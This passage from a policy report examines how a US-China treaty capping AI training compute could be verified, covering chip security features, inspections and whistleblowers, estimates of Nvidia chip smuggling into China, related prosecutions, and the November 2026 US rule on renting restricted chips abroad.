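One layer relies on security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of the code and data behind every model. Confidential Computing, a related feature, could let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights, and without the owner seeing the test. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced versions of the feature, but Baker and colleagues expect attackers could get around the current ones. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million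 H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Network taps avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices. A tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and inspectors check whether the sample fits the work the owner declared. Both governments could examine the design in advance, and technicians could add some versions to existing clusters. To capture all the traffic, however, manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware beside the chips. As of 2025, researchers still had to develop suitable taps and a reliable way to analyse the data the taps collect.

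Another layer combines analogue sensors with repeat calculations. The sensors record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors then re-run random segments of the declared training on chips they trust. If the results match but the site drew more power than the declared work needs, the owner has probably used the chips for something else as well. Baker and colleagues see several unsolved problems. A dishonest owner might fake results that pass the re-run, and small hidden jobs could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Accurate results might also require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

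The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, all of which depend on people. Governments could use them at short notice because they need little or no new technology. A large project also has many people who could talk. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on its Gemini models. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective all three are. A state can pick loyal staff and keep them under surveillance, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project needs fewer people.

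A treaty that took effect soon would therefore have to start without its most precise checks. Scher and colleagues plan for this by keeping inspectors permanently on site, and they cite an estimate that chips secure against a competent state would take two to five years to develop. To make the treaty acceptable to governments, their plan allows lighter checks and less access for foreign inspectors at military and intelligence data centres, although governments would be most tempted to put a covert project there.

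Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might work for small-scale uses, but doubt that sensors or informants would. The MIRI draft applies its checks to clusters a hundred times smaller than those in their study, so even these cautious conclusions may be too optimistic for the smallest sites.

### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

The draft relies on intelligence agencies, informants and short-notice visits to find undeclared clusters. Each country would promise not to interfere with the others' national technical means, such as satellites, or deliberately hide anything from them.

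The draft protects a much wider group of informants than California's SB 53. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, along with their families and close associates, so an electrician who wired an undeclared building would be protected. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. Member countries would have to offer them asylum and safe travel, and a government that punished an informant would be violating the treaty.

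The draft offers no payment for reports, because governments might object to other countries paying their citizens to betray them. Baker and colleagues, however, list financial rewards as a way to encourage reports, along with regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors. Such meetings could matter more than a promise of asylum, which is of little use to a person inside a secret military project who has no safe way to leave the country or even send a message, as may often be the case.

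A tip or a satellite image could lead to a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council called for one, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the country that asked for the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

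That limit rules out using inspections to search for unregistered clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is about enough to power 100 H100s. Inspectors could confirm or dispel a well-founded suspicion, but someone else would have to tell them which site to inspect.

The voting rule is a more serious weakness. The council can approve an inspection only if all its members agree, so the United States and China could each block any inspection on their own territory. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate. A veto in the council would also look suspicious, but the treaty would allow it. Both countries would keep gathering their own intelligence, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. That intelligence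 would probably matter more than inspections for these two countries, which are the most able to build a large hidden cluster.

### Countries that do not sign

A halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, according to Scher and colleagues. They think a halt by both the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before developers in a third country caught up. The treaty therefore has to be enforced even in countries that never agreed to it.

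The draft treaty relies mostly on access to chips to persuade countries to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members' requests to buy chips or the equipment to make them would be refused by default. Scher and colleagues expect that this incentive, together with American and Chinese influence, would bring in nearly every other country. The draft also provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force (see the section on undeclared nuclear plants). Non-members could still rent chips located in a member country, because inspectors would already be monitoring them, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too.

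A non-member would not have to register clusters built from chips it already has, or admit inspectors. The draft encourages members to look for such clusters but does not require them to. AI chips last only a few years in normal use, so an isolated country's stock would slowly lose its value. But 1,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so a country with even a modest stockpile would have plenty of time to reach that total.

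A member could also build up its stock and then leave. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over its covered clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might not work, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They suggest that members could add stronger safeguards, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

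Taiwan, the home of TSMC, needs a separate arrangement because its disputed status complicates its place in any treaty. Scher and colleagues propose modeling it on Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear technology. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement that also includes the United States. The chip treaty would need at least as much cooperation from Taiwan, because its control over new chips would largely fail if inspectors could not enter TSMC's factories.

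## Banned chips in China: smuggling and the data centres that received them

The MIRI draft would deny AI chips to countries that don't join the treaty. The United States has been trying to keep its best chips from China since October 2022, but hundreds of thousands of them have probably arrived there anyway. This is the best-documented case of forbidden compute. American prosecutors have charged alleged smugglers, reporters have interviewed people who sell the chips, and Chinese companies have listed banned servers in loan documents.

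### What the controls forbid

Early US controls covered chip-making machines and particular companies, such as Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Commerce Department extended them in October 2022 to all advanced chips with certain characteristics. A company may still sell such a chip to a Chinese buyer if it has a licence. But the department refuses these licences by default, as C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, explains in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. The rules have changed several times since:

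| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100, need a licence |
| October 2023 | Commerce tightens the limits and widens their scope |
| April 2025 | The H20, a chip Nvidia made to fit the earlier limits, needs a licence too |
| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restriction; China then restricts imports of the chip |
| March 2026 | Nvidia restarts production of the H200 for customers in China |
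| November 2026 | Commerce requires licences for five more countries |

Chinese customers legally bought almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the April 2025 rule stopped the sales. Smugglers replaced part of this supply. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in banned chips entered China between April and July.

The H200 has gone from forbidden to partly allowed. According to a photo caption in Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the new production run in March. The chip still needs a licence, so a Chinese data centre may hold both legal and illegal H200s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have needed a licence from the start, and President Trump has said he does not want them to go to China for now, according to The Business Times'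 *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

The November 2026 rule also restricts sales to some data centres run by third parties (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It covers some renting of chips over the internet as well (see the next section).

All these rules apply to exporters. Epoch AI points out that selling the chips inside China breaks no Chinese law. This explains much about the evidence, because people who divert chips from legal trade have strong reasons to hide it, while those who end up with the chips often have few.

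### The cases in court

In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen wrote that he had found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when the export rules became stricter. His industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. In mid-2024, reporters at The Information, a technology publication, interviewed members of eight smuggling networks. Each network produced evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

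The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with it, including its co-founder Wally Liaw and a contractor, Willy Sun, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reports that from about 2024 the three allegedly used a company in Southeast Asia to hide who the real customers were. Prosecutors allege that this company could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI puts the total at about 80,000 chips.

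According to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to three counts of conspiracy and one of obstructing justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. Prosecutors did not name Supermicro itself in the indictment.

Sun's plea establishes his own guilt, but not Liaw's role or how many servers reached China. The prosecutors' own account leaves that number unclear. Epoch AI reads the indictment as explicitly alleging that $510 million worth arrived, all in April and May 2025. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, gives $150 million for the same two months. Any figure near $2.5 billion relies on the prosecutors' more general statement that "most" of the servers went to China.

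Prosecutors also have surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another person moving serial-number labels onto dummy servers so that inspectors would find the machines they expected. Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers did much the same when they knew an inspection was coming. The MIRI draft would build its register partly on serial numbers, but these cases suggest that an inspector who checks only the labels could certify dummy servers as real.

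A firmer number comes from a smaller American case, a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global, in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about 16 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in 2026 over illegal exports of the B300, a Blackwell chip, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026).

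The other very large allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that became Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia. The company is under US investigation, but the allegation has not come to trial. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so may be in China, in a warehouse, or with another customer in a country where they are legal.

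Reuters' *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026) relays The Information's report that Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, and her relatives helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, and that some ended up serving Alibaba and Tencent. No court has examined the allegation. Megaspeed is not known to have imported that many chips, so if the figure is accurate, much of the supply must have come through other companies.

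### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, more than half of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

A smuggled chip has to be diverted from legal trade and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total using reports of both diversion and resale.

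Epoch AI listed twelve alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025, involving a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. It assumed that 80% of what prosecutors and reporters describe is accurate, that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. Finally, it scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected.

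Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with randomly drawn values. A rough version with the midpoints shows how it works:

- Supermicro: 75% of 141,000 H100e ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 H100e ≈ 56,000
- the ten other cases: ≈ 28,000
- total, at 80% accuracy: 190,000 × 0.8 = 152,000
- scaled up for undetected smuggling: 152,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000. Epoch AI varies the detection rate from 10 to 80% (a note to the report gives the upper end as 60%). Using 10% in the last line gives a total of 1.5 million, and using 80% gives 190,000. Epoch AI's own range for diversion is only slightly wider, at 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected.

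The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 chips and relies on reporters who contacted sellers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for the months of the H20 ban, when a single seller reportedly handled almost $400 million worth of chips. It then added about a fifth for chips that companies obtained without a middleman.

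| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion | to end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | to end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | to end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined figure is a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on diversion because indictments often state quantities. By this estimate, smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips grew less, from 169,000 to 280,000, because buyers were switching to more powerful Blackwell chips.

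### What could be wrong with the estimate

The bottom of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either range that went into it because Epoch AI averages the two estimates. When it draws a low value for diversion, it usually draws a more ordinary one for resale, and the average falls between them. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, and they are not entirely independent. Five of the cases appear on both lists, and much of the evidence for both estimates comes from the same few newspapers. A cautious lower figure would probably be closer to 200,000.

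Epoch AI also based its detection rate on other crimes, taking into account that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that fraud is a better comparison than drug smuggling because chip dealers leave accounts, so one arrest can expose years of earlier sales. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling, and it may be quite different for a company that sells openly online and one that buys quietly for itself.

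Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of the alleged total. If Megaspeed's missing chips were all outside China, the rough sum above would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000. The newer allegation about Alice Huang's network suggests a higher total, because its 240,000 chips are more than Epoch AI counted from all twelve cases after its reductions. They can't simply be added, because some may already be counted and some may have arrived in 2026. The chip types also don't match well, since Epoch AI assumed the missing Megaspeed chips were mostly Blackwells, while The Information describes H100s, H200s and some A100s. Still, if The Information's report is right, Epoch AI's median is more likely to be too low than too high.

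Other researchers have reached similar figures, but the estimates are not independent of one another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and projected 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its own resale estimate. All three therefore depend to some extent on what Chinese sellers have said about their business. CNAS found 132 online listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, and warned that the data were "patchy and likely unreliable".

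### Customs and purchasing records

Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on what smugglers tell reporters. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as goods that passed through a third country or servers without AI chips. But it would be hard to explain the whole gap that way, and these figures cover only one route.

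C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for evidence of restricted Nvidia chips. It describes three pathways by which they probably reach Chinese users.

Some restricted chips go to universities and research institutes. C4ADS found contracts dated from July 2025 to January 2026 in which these institutions bought at least 56 such chips for $1.7 million. The chips were usually a few items in a much larger order, and many of the sellers had no authorisation from Nvidia. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help run a container terminal by remote control.

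These contracts are better evidence that Chinese institutions owned restricted chips than that the chips were smuggled. An A100 that a university buys in 2025 may have entered China before October 2022, while it was still legal to export. The contracts also show that Chinese state institutions were willing to name restricted American chips in records that foreigners could read.

The next pathway is transshipment, in which goods pass through a country where they are legal. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The remaining pathway is opaque ownership, as with Megaspeed. C4ADS traced the company's $4.6 billion of imports and a network of owners who may have ties to China, but it did not establish that the imported chips went to China.

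The shipments and university purchases together come to about $15 million, or 0.6% of the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. The study is good evidence of how the chips travel, but not of how many there are. It also suggests that, for big clusters, a few large importers matter far more than many small orders.

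### Where the chips turned up

Two discoveries in the autumn of 2026 showed that Chinese users had Blackwell chips. In October, the Israeli security company Lava found 32 B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom, as Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. The chips were running a standard Nvidia monitoring tool, which their operator had left open to the internet without a password.

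Lava could identify the chips and the network but not the building, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's figures imply that a Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the chips found are equivalent to about 80 H100s. That is five times the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored clusters, and the chips could all fit in a small server room. Finding chips this way also depends on the operator making a mistake that can be corrected in minutes.

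Bloomberg's reporters made the November discovery by reading loan documents that two companies had filed in China. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, to borrow 96 million yuan ($14 million) from a Shanghai bank. The rack was at a data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project, which has links to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

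Reporters traced the rack to its manufacturer, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, by looking up the serial number from the loan documents in a public warranty database (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Gigabyte would not say who first bought the rack, and nobody has established how it got to Shanghai. Jensen Huang once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. A standard one is two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

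The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a Blackwell server at the same site to borrow 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips. If those are standard eight-chip servers, they and Shuoyao's rack hold about 440 H100-equivalents. The owners would have to register that much compute under the MIRI draft and under Miotti and colleagues' proposal, but not under Aguirre's.

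Satellite images would not have revealed this violation, because data centres are legal in Shanghai and one with banned chips looks much the same from above as one with Huawei chips or licensed H200s. A serial number exposed the rack, and only because a bank wanted to know exactly what it was lending against. Lenders, insurers and warranty departments have their own reasons to record which machines exist and where they are. An enforcer with the power to demand those records and Gigabyte's sales records could have continued the search where the reporters had to stop.

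Shuoyao could safely give its bank the serial number because owning the rack broke no Chinese law. If China signed an agreement like the MIRI draft, its customs officers and courts would act against smugglers instead of ignoring them, and sellers could no longer advertise online. Fewer chips would get through, but buyers would also stop naming them in contracts and loan documents, so the chips that did get through would probably be harder for outsiders to detect.

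### Is smuggling "a drop in the bucket"?

Nvidia responded to the China Telecom discovery by calling chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", Tom's Hardware reports. This is defensible as a description of Nvidia's worldwide business, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute, and the 32 chips in the China Telecom discovery are almost nothing by comparison.

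On every published estimate, smuggled chips make up more than a negligible share of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Even the lowest figure in the combined range for smuggled chips, 290,000, would be a fifth of the country's total. Smuggling could be negligible only if the allegations about both Supermicro and Megaspeed were almost entirely unfounded, and Sun has already pleaded guilty in the Supermicro case.

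Smuggling on this scale would not necessarily defeat a ban on large clusters, because the chips are spread among many owners. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. At 40% utilisation, 250 H100s would take about four months to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 2,000 would take two weeks, so ordinary smuggling orders could be enough to break the MIRI draft's training limit. The same 2,000 chips would need four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so buyers of this size would pose little threat to a rule set at that level or higher.

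The danger to a more lenient rule is that someone gathers the smuggled chips in one place. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half the compute of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world. There is no evidence that anyone has put more than a fraction of it in one place. But a government that wanted a secret cluster could buy from the same middlemen, and its purchases would be hard to tell apart from commercial ones.

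Nvidia checks some orders. One broker's $120 million order was large enough that Nvidia staff inspected the equipment to see that it was properly installed, but Epoch AI still counts that order among the chips that reached China. According to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026), the company announced an expanded export-control programme on November 30, 2026, the week Jensen Huang was due to testify to Congress. Huang had resigned on November 12 amid concern about his relationship with Alice Huang, and Nvidia had since reinstated him. The company is also working on a tool to track its chips.

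### The agency that enforces the controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export licences and investigates violations. Members of both parties have objected to proposed cuts to its budget (*BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, Washington Trade & Tariff Letter). In *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (CBS News, 2026), some former Commerce officials say the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. They blame "chaos" and micromanagement under the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. If their accounts are even partly right, more money alone would not fix the weak enforcement.

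The US government has been relying more on punishment to enforce its export controls. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties for violations are rising while official training and outreach have slowed, and pending legislation could raise fines further. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) likewise describes a department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry.

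Heavier penalties should deter a large American manufacturer fairly well, because it has a lot to lose, but they will do much less to deter a small reseller in China or a front company in Southeast Asia that can close within a week. To catch these smaller companies, BIS needs manufacturers to notice when a customer orders more servers than it could possibly use. C4ADS points out that exporters must already trace their chips to the final user, but that BIS enforces this rule inconsistently. C4ADS recommends stricter checks on middlemen and closer work with governments in Southeast Asia.

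Enforcement is also slow. BIS stopped Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before prosecutors made the case public, but the alleged scheme had been running since about 2024 and most of the servers had already gone. American courts can imprison the people who sent them, but BIS has no power to enter a data centre in Shanghai and switch off the chips.

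## Renting restricted chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import an Nvidia chip can rent one in a data centre in another country and use it over the internet. Until November 2026, American export rules generally allowed this, however many chips the company used. This was because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

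The rules on owning chips were much stricter. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to another country. A Shanghai company therefore could not buy a server with these chips to use in Jakarta unless the exporter had a licence, but it could rent the same server from an Indonesian owner.

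### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, did exactly this. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* retells a Wall Street Journal investigation of the deal, which involved four companies:

| Company | Based in | Part in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | California | Sold the chips to Aivres |
| Aivres | California | Built the servers, found the customer and sold the racks to Indosat |
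| Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | Indonesia | Bought the racks and runs them in Jakarta |
| INF Tech | Shanghai | Uses the chips under a contract with Indosat |

Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 racks of 72 Blackwell chips, 2,304 chips in all, and had installed them by October 2025. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so together they equal roughly 5,800 H100s. If INF Tech used them all for one training run at 40% utilisation, the run would reach 10^24 FLOP in five days and 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months.

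Lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal. As an American company, Aivres could buy from Nvidia freely, although some people claim that Inspur, a Chinese firm on a US blacklist, owns part of it. Sales to Indonesia did not need a licence at the time. INF Tech never took possession of the chips, and neither it nor Indosat was on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have prevented the deal, according to Tom's Hardware, but the Trump administration never enforced the rule.

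Under the old rules, a seller could also ship chips knowing that a Chinese company would use all of them, so nobody needed to hide the customer. The Journal's sources said that Aivres found INF Tech first and that Indosat bought the racks only once it had the contract. INF Tech says it does no military research, but critics of such deals say the Chinese government can compel any company to cooperate with it.

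The difference between owning chips and using them also makes accusations harder to judge. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that in July 2026 a White House official said the Beijing developer Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Even if the official was right, Moonshot may not have broken any export rule if it rented the chips abroad.

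### The rule of November 2026

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out. It is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be in any country, and indirect access counts. BIS will consider each application on its merits, so the rule is not an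 outright ban.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For H100s:

- TPP of one chip: 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

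An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but each number is half as long, so its TPP stays the same. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity over number formats in Executive Order 14110. INF Tech's chips come to more than seven times the threshold.

A Chinese company could still rent just under 760 H100s without anyone needing a licence under this part of the rule. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in 38 days, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold is therefore a serious obstacle to training a frontier model, but a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would take about four months.

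Data centres count as one if their operator has networked them to share resources and work as a unified whole. If a data centre starts to supply a significant volume to Chinese companies after receiving its chips, its owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get one, or they "face future export restrictions".

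That phrase shows how limited BIS's power is over chips already abroad. BIS can't switch off a rack in Jakarta, but it can block the owner from buying more chips. That threat should work well against a company that wants each new generation of chips, but less well against one that is content with what it has. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable."

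A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. A repeat of the Indosat deal would now need a licence because of both the destination and the customer.

Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers and check for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. In effect, BIS is asking private companies to do most of the checking and foreign governments to make sure they do it.

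Foreigners' use of chips inside the United States is harder to restrict, because the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that experts convened by their think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, thought limits on overseas data centres were "quite doable", since the government can attach conditions to the export. The experts thought it would be legally harder to restrict foreigners' use of chips on American soil. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would help settle that legal question by extending export-control powers to cloud services.

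The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS has to enforce, which a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations called unprecedented in their experience, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### The first weeks

The rule has been in force for just over two weeks, and much of the evidence about its effects comes from unnamed sources. In the week the United States announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to two sources cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal was larger than Indosat's purchase for INF Tech.

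Moonshot also expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The rule does not restrict smaller rentals and allows BIS to license larger ones, so Moonshot's estimate for a complete cut-off may not predict the rule's effect.

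Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is already late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One unnamed person told The Business Times that the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the same person partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The effects of the restrictions and the safeguards will be hard to separate.

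The effect on data centres is clearer. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule and reports that banks have put related loans on hold. Nvidia has reportedly told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. According to Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026), the company had also warned customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

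Not all of this is due to the rule. Earlier in November, Nvidia had reportedly told its cloud partners to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The hourly price of renting a B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The drop fits a loss of Chinese customers, but it is small, and either the rule or Nvidia's limit could have caused it.

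### What a cloud provider can see

Rented chips are in some respects easier to police than exported ones. The company renting them out knows who signed the contract, which account pays, and how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Tang and Tran point out that it could also, in principle, reduce or cut off access in real time.

The provider can also use billing records to calculate the most training a customer could have done, without looking at any of the customer's data. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days cannot perform more than 2.6 × 10^24 operations, and at 40% utilisation would perform about 10^24.

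The provider cannot tell from the bill what the operations were for. The customer might be training a language model, running a finished one or simulating the weather. The classifiers that Ansari describes could offer clues, at least about customers who are not hiding their work. The provider would generally have to read a customer's code and files to be sure which model the customer is training, and on what data.

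The November rule mostly avoids this problem because its requirements depend on who the customer is and how much capacity the customer gets. The exception is commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for social media users and need no licence under the data-centre part of the rule. For example, Alibaba runs online shops and develops language models. If it rented a large cluster for recommendations, the provider would have to find out whether it was using the chips for anything else.

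Identity is harder to check than usage because the customer named in the contract may be acting for someone else. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese-linked users have hidden behind intermediaries in countries with permissive cloud rules. The New York Times reported, according to The Business Times, that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data centre owned by the conglomerate YTL. A data centre owner in such an arrangement deals with the intermediary and might never meet the final user. The rule covers indirect access, but it only helps if someone traces the arrangement to the final user.

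A customer can also divide its work among several providers, so that each sees only a rental below the threshold. Members of Tang and Tran's working group noted that if a developer could split a job across about ten clusters, the threshold would have to be ten times lower to catch it, or about 76 H100s instead of 760 under the November rule. Providers could instead compare payment details, login times and the way customers coordinate their machines to find accounts that belong to the same customer. But competing companies are unlikely to share these records unless a government makes them, and the rule creates no general register of rentals.

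### Privacy, cost and trade

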